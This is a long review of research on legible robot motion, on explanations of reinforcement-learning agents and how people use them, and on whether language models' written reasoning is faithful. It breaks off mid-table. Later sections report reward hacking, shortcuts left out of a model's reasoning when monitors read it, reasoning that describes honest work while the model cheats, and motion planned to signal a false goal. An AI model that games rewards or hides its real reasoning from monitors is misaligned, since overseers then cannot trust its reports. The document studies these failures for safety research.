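The weights f(t) are larger early in the movement, when the information is most useful. Dragan and Srinivasa's planner starts from the most efficient path and adjusts it step by step to raise this score. The resulting paths are exaggerated, a standard technique in animation, even though the planner contains no rule about exaggeration. With three cups in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because any curve suggests one of its neighbours.

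The model includes only the goals on its list, so the further right the hand swings, the less likely the left cup becomes. But a real observer starts to wonder whether the robot is broken or heading somewhere else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore set a limit on the path's cost. In a test with 297 people watching a moving dot, people inferred the goal better as the limit rose to 40, but higher limits brought no further improvement. Dragan and Srinivasa then showed 90 people only the first half of the path. These people were less confident about the goal with a limit of 320 than with 40, and more likely to think the dot was going to neither goal.

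### Do people infer the goal sooner, and trust the robot more?

Dragan and Srinivasa also showed online participants videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm, and asked them to stop the video once they knew the goal. On a score combining speed and correctness, legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable paths 5.73. Random guessing would score about 2.5. The difference between the two types of path was statistically significant, but path type explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

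Viewers did not find HERB's supposedly predictable path any more predictable than its legible one. One reason may be that people have different ideas of efficient movement. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle, each gave a different answer. One person expected it to move one joint at a time, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above.

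In 2015, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person gathered the ingredients for that colour. Each person worked with legible motion, predictable motion and "functional" motion, which avoided collisions but could take a roundabout path. When the cups were close together, people identified the right one in 33% less time with legible motion than with predictable motion. When the cups were further apart, there was no difference. Even when the cups were close together, the total time to complete the order did not differ significantly. Some people who had guessed early kept looking back at the robot to check.

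Participants also rated their trust in the robot. They trusted it clearly less when it moved functionally, but their trust did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion. The researchers had generated several functional paths and chosen the least legible, and one participant complained that the robot "tricked me". The result is therefore better evidence that confusing motion lowers trust than that legible motion raises it. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier work in which legible motion did improve trust, comfort and perceived safety, although recognizing a robot's goal sooner is not evidence that the robot will complete the task successfully.

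Participants in the tea study tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the motion designed to be predictable. But when 16 other people simply compared videos with what they had expected, about 70% of their choices favoured the motion designed to be predictable. People who have to coordinate with a robot seem to regard whatever motion helps them as natural, so a questionnaire about expectations may partly measure usefulness.

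Legible motion can also show what a robot has inferred about a person. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot while it infers where they want to go and helps them get there. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a controller that chooses actions based on how much they advance the task and how clearly they distinguish between goals. Among 15 participants, the average intuitiveness rating was 8.25 with this controller and 5.08 with a standard one. The effort of controlling the robot was 27% lower, compared with 47% lower in simulation.

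*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) cites a review of ways to signal a goal besides motion, including gaze, lights, displays and augmented reality. A light on the correct cup would need no detour, but people would have to notice it and know what it meant.

### Meeting expectations or correcting them

People can be puzzled by how a robot pursues a goal even when they set the goal themselves. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It could close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may be the easiest plan.

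A plan is explicable if it makes sense given the person's own model of the robot, meaning their beliefs about what it can do and what its actions cost. Zhang and colleagues have the robot choose the plan π that minimises

cost(π) + α · dist(π, π_H)

where π_H is the plan the person expects, dist measures how far apart the two plans are, and α sets how much this matters. The parcel robot shows what is at stake. Suppose a visitor expects it to take the short route through the hall, and the distance between the two routes counts as 1. The hall is worth 2.8 points less than the corridor, so the robot takes the corridor if α is below 2.8. Above that it meets the visitor's expectations, and falls one time in five.

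The robot can't see the person's model, so it has to learn what people find explicable. Zhang and colleagues have people label each action in a plan with the task it seems to serve, or leave it blank if it seems pointless. If a rover drove to one square and then straight back, those moves would be left blank. A plan's score is the share of its actions that have a label, and a model trained on such examples predicts the labels for new plans. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, apply a similar idea to a self-driving car. A sharp, precisely calculated lane change may be best for a car with superior sensors and steering, but a passenger may think it reckless.

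The robot can instead keep its plan and tell the person what is wrong with their model of the robot. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call this model reconciliation in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Their example is Fetch, a mobile robot that may topple if it drives without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. To move a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. Someone who does not know about the balance problem will think the tuck is a wasted step.

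The person is missing three facts: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. An algorithm searches for the smallest set of corrections that would make the robot's plan the best one in the person's model too. Here the first fact is enough. This explanation is short, but learning another true fact can make the plan look wrong again. If the person then learned only that driving requires a lowered torso, they would expect a separate step for lowering it. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a more detailed type of explanation that holds up under any further correction.

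Their method assumes that the robot knows the person's model and that the person can plan as well as the robot. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) acknowledges that people are not perfectly rational but reports that the explanations have still been useful in many scenarios. The corrections also always move the person's model towards the robot's, even when the robot's is wrong. If the parcel robot had learned about wet floors in another building and wrongly applied that to this one, it would pass its mistake on to the visitor.

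RL agents often have no explicit model to compare with a person's. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (2022) proposes changing the MDP until the agent behaves as the observer expected, and using the changes as the explanation. If the parcel robot's MDP had no chance of a fall, the hall would return 7 and the corridor 4, so the robot would take the hall. The risk of falling therefore explains why the robot unexpectedly took the corridor.

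Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2021), in *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation*, use a related method to correct a person's behaviour. Their system infers the reward function the person seems to be following, finds the errors that would lead them astray, and searches for a short message to fix those errors. In a simulated evacuation, the system tells the person that the central hallway is on fire. This is not true of every part of the hallway, but it still leads the person to the best route. The system selects messages for their effect on the person's plan, so an effective message may not be entirely accurate.

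### Training an agent to be legible

An RL agent can learn legible behaviour if designers add a term to its reward:

r = r_task + λ · P(true goal | state, action)

The second term is the probability that an observer would assign to the true goal after seeing the action, and λ sets the weight given to clarity. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) tested agents trained on the second term. They first trained ordinary agents on the task, then used the result to train a legible leader. In one test, a leader and a follower had to collect six pieces of food from a grid together. Only the leader knew the order, so the follower had to infer each target from the leader's moves.

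Faria and colleagues ran about 250 simulations with each type of leader on each of seven grid sizes. With a legible leader, the follower identified the next target up to one step sooner on small grids and about 8 to 17 steps sooner on large ones. Teams with a legible leader finished significantly faster on five of the seven sizes and about equally fast on the other two. The followers were programs that inferred goals with Bayes' rule, much as the training method assumes observers do, so people may find the leader's goal harder to infer.

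In a second test, two hunters chased seven prey that fled from them. On a 10 × 10 grid, teams with a legible leader caught all the prey in about 90 steps, compared with 113 for ordinary teams. This advantage disappeared on larger grids. Faria and colleagues suggest that a leader that takes time to signal its target gives the prey more chance to cluster.

Legibility can also work badly as the only reward. In maze experiments, *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) found that once the observer was almost sure of the goal, the remaining rewards became so small that the planning algorithm had difficulty finding a proper policy. Adding a second reward term helped. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, also needed a term to balance legibility against efficiency when they planned sequences of actions in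 standard test problems. Legibility could be improved much less in some of these problems than in others.

Recent work on robot arms often uses diffusion models, which generate a whole movement by gradually removing noise from a random one. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier diffusion model for relying on hand-tuned settings and ignoring how ambiguous the scene is. If only one cup is within reach, for example, exaggerating the movement to show the arm's goal makes it less efficient and gives the observer no new information.

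### Signalling a false goal

The legibility formula does not require the signalled goal to be the true one. If a designer replaces G* with a decoy, the same optimisation produces a path that makes observers confident of the wrong goal. In the example of the two cups, a hand reaching for the left cup could begin with the bent path's 15 cm towards the right. The observer would be 93% sure that it was reaching for the right-hand cup, and the hand would then cross to the left, travelling about 48 cm in all. The false signal adds 7 cm to the path, compared with 2 cm for the honest one, but a designer with a reason to deceive might accept the extra distance. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the method to deception, and *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses the same kind of observer model to plan legible and illegible paths when there are several observers.

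A person who sees the hand arrive at the left cup will discover the trick and can discount the next signal. This check works for a movement that lasts a few seconds, but it is much weaker when a goal takes months to reach or nobody sees the result.

Even when an agent signals its goal honestly, the signal can only show which of the goals on the designers' list it is pursuing. A clear reach shows which cup the robot is going for, but not whether training has taught it to help make tea or merely to do whatever earns reward.

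Explicable behaviour can mislead people even without a decoy, because it fits what they already believe about the agent, including any mistaken beliefs. If a self-driving car always changes lanes gently, its passenger may keep believing that it drives like a person and be unprepared for a sharp manoeuvre in an emergency.

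## Do explanations help people understand agents and rely on them correctly?

Researchers who propose a way of explaining RL agents rarely test it on people. Fewer than a quarter of the papers in Saulières's survey report a user study, and an earlier survey by Milani and colleagues found one in 16 of 74 papers, about the same share. Existing studies measure different things, and an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another.

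Suppose the parcel robot's screen shows "more steps, but no falls" as the robot turns into the corridor. A visitor may like the message, understand the robot better and so predict which way it will go on a dry day, or trust the robot more. The visitor may also rely on it correctly, handing over a parcel when the robot will deliver it safely and carrying the parcel when it won't. None of these outcomes guarantees the others. People can like an explanation that misleads them, and someone who comes to understand a bad agent should trust it less.

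Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish subjective measures of what people think of an explanation from objective measures of what they can do with it. For example, experimenters can ask people to predict the agent's next action, name its goal, or change the situation so that it would act differently. When a person and an agent work together, experimenters can record the team's score or count how often the two get in each other's way. These tests also have weaknesses, since the next action may be easy to guess and a team may score well without using the explanation.

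Gyevnar and Towers complain that researchers often call an explanation successful because people rated it highly. In *Why?* (2021), for example, ten graduate students and three researchers who study HIV and vaccines rated visual and written explanations of an agent's decisions. The experimenters timed how long participants took to report that they understood. This measures whether people feel they understand, which they can do even when they are wrong.

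### Can people tell what goal an agent is pursuing?

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared people's ratings with their performance. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different reward functions. One agent earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and the ghosts the pills make edible, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost points while it was alive, so it learned to die quickly, which is behavior a developer would want to notice even though no sensible player would play that way.

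The researchers showed 100 people moments from the game, each with an explanation of what an agent would do there, and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Each person answered four questions with each of four types of explanation: a video of the agent acting in a similar situation during training, a summary of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps, a sentence describing its next action, and a saliency map made with SARFA, the method that Puri and colleagues tested on chess puzzles. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

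| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants' ratings of these methods did not match how accurately they answered. They thought they understood the next-action sentence almost as well as the video, but their answers with it were little better than guesses. They rated the expected rewards lowest, although these came second in accuracy. They were also overconfident. With the next-action sentence, they marked 220 of their 400 answers "confident" or "very confident", and only about 28% of those were right. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only with the video, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones.

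The expected rewards ranked second mostly because of one goal. Only the agent that tried to die had negative rewards, so people could recognise it by the minus sign, and they identified it 50.5% of the time. They averaged about 30% for the other three goals. Similarly, people who saw the next-action sentence recognised the survival goal 46.5% of the time, but they chose "survive" in 36% of all their answers, so some of this success was probably luck.

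People shown saliency maps tended to make the same mistakes, although their score of 22.5% was close to the 25% expected from guessing. Guesses would have produced a fairly even spread of mistakes, but the most common answer for each of the four agents was wrong. People most often mistook the dot-eater for the ghost-hunter, the ghost-hunter for the survivor, the survivor for the ghost-hunter, and the agent that was trying to die for the dot-eater.

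Towers and colleagues explain this by noting that a viewer of the map has to work out which goal would make the highlighted parts of the screen important. This works only if the network relies on the same things that people would consider important for that goal. If some dots light up, a viewer will naturally think that the agent wants to eat them, but the network may be using the dots to tell which part of the maze it is in. Many viewers will then make the same mistake. Atrey and colleagues had warned that interpretations of saliency maps can be highly subjective, but shared misreadings may be worse, because asking a colleague for a second opinion won't reveal them. However, for the agent that was trying to die, 37% of answers were "eat dots" and the next most popular choice got 25%, so the pattern was not overwhelming.

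The experiment had no group without an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including one, although they suggest that a description of the next action can serve as a baseline. The most successful explanation was a recording of the agent at work, so people may have done well with it because it is easier to infer a goal from behaviour than from facts about a network. Towers and colleagues add that some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and that the agents sometimes played badly at pursuing their own goals. Clearer instructions might have raised the scores, but they would not remove the mismatch between what people find important and what networks rely on.

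### Describing an agent and predicting its next move

An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it chose one of four objects to attack. After each of 14 decisions, one group saw saliency maps and another saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

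At the end, the participants described in writing how the agent made its decisions. People who had seen both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than people who had seen neither. The agent's Q-values were too pessimistic because they still included penalties for attacking its own side. It had sometimes made such attacks at random while exploring during training, but it no longer made them unless it had no other target. Only eight people noticed that the agent was too pessimistic, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The evidence that saliency maps provided a benefit of their own is weaker. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die had seen the maps, but so had about half of all participants.

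Better descriptions of the agent did not lead to better predictions of its actions. Before each explanation, participants predicted what the agent would attack next, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. When the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of its kind, every group did worse than chance. At three other decisions, people who saw both kinds of explanation were the least accurate, and people who saw neither were the most accurate. One person without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while people with both tried to account for everything on the screen. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, and the other three groups combined did so ten times. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) similarly found that saliency maps marking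 whole objects helped people predict a Pac-Man agent's moves no more than plain screenshots did.

The format of an explanation can matter even when its content stays the same. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) showed 231 people the policy of a simulated self-driving car on a motorway. Each group saw it as either a decision tree, a block of text, a simplified text or a short program. Participants predicted the car's behaviour in four videos before and after seeing the explanation.

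People who saw the tree got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people who saw the simplified text, after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. But people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful, so, like the participants in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, they did not prefer the explanation that helped them most. The researchers found no significant effect of format on trust in the car.

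Every explanation format had the unusual advantage of describing the car's policy exactly, because the policy was itself a small decision tree from a collection that people had specified. A tree fitted to a neural network may be larger, less accurate or both, and people may do worse with it.

### When an explanation comes with bad advice

People rely on an agent correctly if they accept its good advice and reject its bad advice. Most experiments on this use classifiers that advise on one decision at a time, so their results apply to RL agents only by analogy. But these experiments still show how a study can make reliance look better than it is.

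Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions with the help of an adviser that is right 80 times. The person follows 80% of the good advice and 40% of the bad, and gets 64 + 12 = 76 answers right. If an explanation makes all advice more persuasive, so that the person follows 90% of the good and 50% of the bad, the score rises to 72 + 10 = 82. The score rises because the person follows a fairly accurate adviser more often, not because they are better at telling good advice from bad. If the adviser were right only 50 times, the score would be 70 with or without the explanation.

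Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies had mostly used very accurate AI advisers. In one of those studies, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They were right 51.1% of the time without help and 74.6% with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so it would have been best to let the AI decide alone. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test.

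In every condition, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. But explanations did not improve performance significantly more than showing only the AI's confidence. They often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. An adaptive version explained only the AI's answer when its confidence was high, and also gave the case for the alternative when its confidence was low. There were signs that this moved people's agreement with the AI in the right direction, but it did not significantly increase accuracy.

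Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that such results depend on how much work it takes to check the advice. Checking is worth the effort, roughly, if

q · B > C

where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, B is the benefit of catching a mistake and C is the effort of checking. In earlier experiments, explanations often did little to reduce C. Reading an AI's explanation of its answer to a comprehension question can take about as much effort as reading the passage, so many people accept the answer without checking it.

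Five studies tested this idea with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong advice equally often with and without an explanation. In mazes that took much more effort to solve without help, explanations reduced this overreliance, and the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also accepted wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them more money.

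This reply undermines the conclusion that explanations inevitably make people too trusting, without contradicting Bansal and colleagues' results. It also suggests that explanations of RL agents could help if they make the agent's choices easier to check. "More steps, but no falls" gives the parcel robot's visitor something to check, since a glance at the hall floor shows whether it is wet. Telling someone that one chess move is worth 0.8 and another 0.6 makes checking no easier, because they would still have to work out the rest of the game. A maze is an unusually favourable case, since anyone can check a route by tracing it. An RL agent may choose an action because of its effect much later, and then there may be no quick way to check it.

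Designers can also make people think before they accept advice, for instance by delaying the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which such measures reduced reliance on wrong advice, but also on correct advice. People performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a designer who tried to maximise trust would have rejected those conditions.

### Confidence scores and selective advice

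A confidence score is much quicker to read than an explanation, and people can use it to decide which answers to check. Calibrated confidence matches how often the system is right. For example, if a calibrated system forecasts rain with 80% confidence on 100 days, it should rain on about 80 of them. In Li and Steyvers's dot experiment, most people learned to correct for an overconfident AI when they got immediate feedback. Correcting the scores before anyone sees them seems simpler.

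Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether calibrating a system's forecasts changes people's trust and decisions. In their study, 150 people decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast, and 175 decided whether to approve loans. Calibration made no significant difference to people's stated trust, and their decisions followed the calibrated forecasts about as closely as the uncalibrated ones. However, the uncalibrated system's probabilities were already fairly close to the observed frequencies, differing on average by about 9 percentage points for rain and 6 for loans. People would have had difficulty noticing errors of this size in the 20 cases they saw, and each version had only 30 or 35 participants.

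The researchers also adjusted the numbers to allow for how people interpret probabilities. According to prospect theory, a theory of how people make risky choices, people treat a stated probability p as if it were

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ at 0.71, the value the researchers took from an international survey, the formula converts a stated 90% to about 79% and a stated 10% to about 17%. The adjustment approximately reverses this formula, so it raises high probabilities and lowers low ones. When the researchers applied it to the calibrated forecasts, people's decisions followed the predictions significantly more closely than with calibration alone, but their stated trust did not change.

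A closer match to the predictions may improve decisions if the predictions are good, but it would also make people follow bad ones more closely. The adjusted number is also no longer calibrated, so anyone who takes an adjusted 90% literally or uses it in a calculation will be overconfident. Nizri and colleagues cite work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which an AI that overstated its confidence helped people make more accurate decisions. A designer may therefore have to choose between a calibrated number and one that leads the average user to better decisions. In another study they cite, by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, confidence scores helped people match their trust to the AI's ability, but improving joint decisions also required people to know things that the AI did not.

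The system can also offer advice only some of the time. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes a method by Noti and Chen that learns when to show people an AI's advice. The method improved the decisions that people and the AI made together, but it has to be built into the advice system. Henrique and Santos propose a separate indicator that leaves the advice visible and shows whether to trust it.

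Their indicator uses a contextual bandit, a simple kind of RL in which each choice earns a reward but has no effect on the next situation. From the facts of the case and the opinions of the person and the AI, it estimates which choice will earn the most, then marks as trustworthy any opinion that agrees with that choice. To measure how well a team has placed its trust, Henrique and Santos subtract the reward the team earned from the reward the best choices would have earned, so 0 is a perfect score. But the score partly measures ability as well as trust, because when there are more than two options and the person and the AI are both wrong, distrusting both does not reveal the right answer.

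Participants in earlier studies of AI advice would have earned 10% to 38% more reward by following the indicator. None of them saw it, so these figures assume that they would have obeyed it. Real users might ignore the indicator, or follow it when it is wrong. They would also need a reason to trust it, because it is a learned system that gives advice without an explanation.

### What short experiments leave out

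The participants in most of these experiments had little to lose, as when they decided whether to cancel an imaginary picnic. Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding about payment suggests that people check more carefully when mistakes matter to them, so these experiments may show more overreliance than there would be in a hospital. But someone with many other things to do at work may check less than a paid participant with only one task.

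The experiments were also short. Half the participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study finished all 16 questions in about 14 minutes. Tambwekar and Gombolay decided against a widely used questionnaire on trust in explainable AI because it is meant for people with considerable experience of the system, and their participants had about 20 minutes. People who use an agent for months may learn which explanations to ignore, or stop reading them. They may also keep believing an explanation that was accurate until the makers retrained the agent.

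Tests on beginners also don't show how useful an explanation is to an expert. Gyevnar and Towers point out that an explanation may help a researcher find a fault but not help the public decide how far to trust an agent. Juozapaitis and colleagues used reward decomposition to trace an error in their own software, a task that few of the volunteers in these studies could have attempted with any kind of explanation.

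## Do the written reasons of language-model agents match their behaviour?

Most RL agents need a separate method to explain their behaviour, but a language model trained with RL already produces something that looks like an explanation. Before it answers a question or takes an action, it writes a passage of reasoning, known as a chain of thought. If such a model controlled the parcel robot, it might write that the hall floor looks wet and the corridor is safer, then send the robot down the corridor. The visitor would then have a reason in plain English.

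Developers usually reward the final answer or the result of the action, so training strengthens whatever reasoning leads to high scores, whether or not it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls reasoning faithful to the extent that the written steps match the ones the model actually used. The steps a model actually used are difficult to read directly from the network, so researchers look for behaviour that the written reasoning cannot explain. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A. Each answer may come with sensible reasoning, but the model probably did not reach both by comparing the rivers' lengths.

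### Planting a hint

In the standard test, researchers ask a question, record the model's answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a different answer. The hint might be that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. The score is

faithfulness rate = switches with the hint acknowledged / all switches to the hinted answer

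If a hint changes 30 out of 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 of those 30 cases, the acknowledgement rate is 40%. The other 70 questions don't count, even if the hint made the model more confident in an answer it had already chosen.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions from MMLU (many academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

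Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and more explicit versions of the six hints. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with a model's size. It also varied widely with the type of hint. The highest rate was 79.4%, for hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key. The rate was 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 35.5% for a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. The last two resemble things a user might mention without meaning to influence the answer.

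DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment may explain the difference. The method of judging also has a large effect. For the main figures, Young used another language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For a second set, Young searched for keywords first and used a panel of models only for the remaining cases. The second method gave a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with 53.9% by the first. Reasoning that mentions the professor and then justifies the same answer on unrelated grounds would pass the keyword search but might fail the first method, which is stricter. The model Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh by the first method and first by the second.

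*CRoS* (2026) describes a stricter version of the test that uses only questions the model answers correctly without the hint. The questions are open-ended, because a model choosing among four options may pick the hinted one by chance. But the hints, like Young's, all point to wrong answers, which may make models look more faithful than they are. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

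### How training can separate reasons from behaviour

Rewarding correct answers does not seem to be enough to make a model's written reasoning faithful to its behaviour. Young reports that in the Anthropic study, this training improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains levelled off. When models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of cases. Exploiting hints in this way is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend.

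Penalising bad reasoning can make an agent's written reasons match its behaviour less closely. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point if its program passes a set of tests and loses 1 point if an automated judge catches it taking a shortcut, such as writing code that works only on those tests. Honest programs pass half the time and shortcuts pass 90% of the time. The judge catches 20% of shortcuts from the code alone, but 80% if it can also read reasoning that discusses them. The average rewards would be as follows.

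| Behaviour | Judge reads only the code | Judge also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, discussed in the reasoning | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the judge reads only the code, the agent gains nothing by leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning. If the judge also reads the reasoning, discussing a shortcut becomes the agent's worst option, but taking one without mentioning it is still the best. Training can therefore produce unmentioned shortcuts even if the agent doesn't intend to hide them.

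Something similar happened by accident at Google. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. They give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

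According to Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the 61% is a fall in how often words related to hacking appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, solution features associated with reward hacking rose by 26%. Someone monitoring only the wording would have thought that shortcuts were becoming much rarer, when they were probably becoming more common.

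In a comparable run where the process that set the reward no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But the run with the penalty was small and not part of any production model, so it does not establish whether the released Gemini 4 Argon hides its shortcuts or how strong the effect would be in a larger run. The penalty also cannot explain the 11.2% of shortcuts that went unmentioned at the start. Even at the end, the reasoning mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts.

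Training can make a model's written reasons differ from its behaviour even when nobody is trying to control what it writes. Engineers often add a KL penalty, which discourages a model from producing text too different from what it would have produced before training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a forum post about experiments with open models, found that models trained with this penalty learned to cheat while their reasoning described solving the problem properly. One plausible explanation is that the penalty preserved the original model's honest-sounding reasoning while the reward changed what the model did.

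### When a model needs its reasoning

Written reasoning may be least faithful in a hint test, because a model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out. In a harder task, such as a long calculation, a standard language model has to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps, because it does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces. The text is then part of how the model reaches its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two works from 2025, one by Emmons and colleagues and one by Von Arx, in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well.

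Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the text short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the altered part. They found less faithful reasoning on easier addition problems. Replacing the reasoning with rows of full stops did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of real reasoning did not come merely from extra computing time.

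Reasoning can also be useful without being complete, as Baker and colleagues argue in work that Young cites. If an agent's reasoning describes a plan to cheat on a test, its developers learn something important, even if the agent cheats at other times without mentioning it. They can conclude much less from reasoning that never mentions cheating.

A model that has to write down some of its reasoning may still leave out relevant parts. When planning a long delivery route, for example, it may have to list the stops but can omit the user remark that made it avoid one street. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites work by Boppana and colleagues in which models often kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. Future models may need to write less. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, describes a technique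 called "recurrent depth" that reportedly lets OpenAI's Astra model work outside the usual sequence of written steps.

### What readers make of the reasoning

Many users never see a model's full reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary. The final answer also often leaves out what influenced it. When Young searched for keywords in cases where a hint had changed the answer, about 87.5% of the reasoning passages mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning and leave out most of it anyway.

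People who read the full text of a model's reasoning can easily misunderstand how the model used it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and recorded whether a later sentence changed. They then asked 80 people with university degrees which of four earlier sentences had changed the later one when deleted.

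One problem asked how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Partway through its reasoning, the model wrote that each sprint is 60 metres. Deleting an earlier sentence that gave the same distance made no difference, but a remark about breaking the problem down step by step did influence what the model wrote. Over 50 such questions, people correctly identified the influential sentence 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Even when at least half of them agreed, the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time.

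This demanding test measures what leads to the next sentence, which may have little effect on the final answer. In the sprint example, deleting the remark made the model start by considering what to find first. A reader could miss that connection and still understand why James runs 540 metres a week. The problems were also easy for the models, so the models may not have needed much of the reasoning.

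Palod and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's reasoning helps people decide which of its answers to accept. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which most participants could not solve themselves. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw different material with the answers.

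| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
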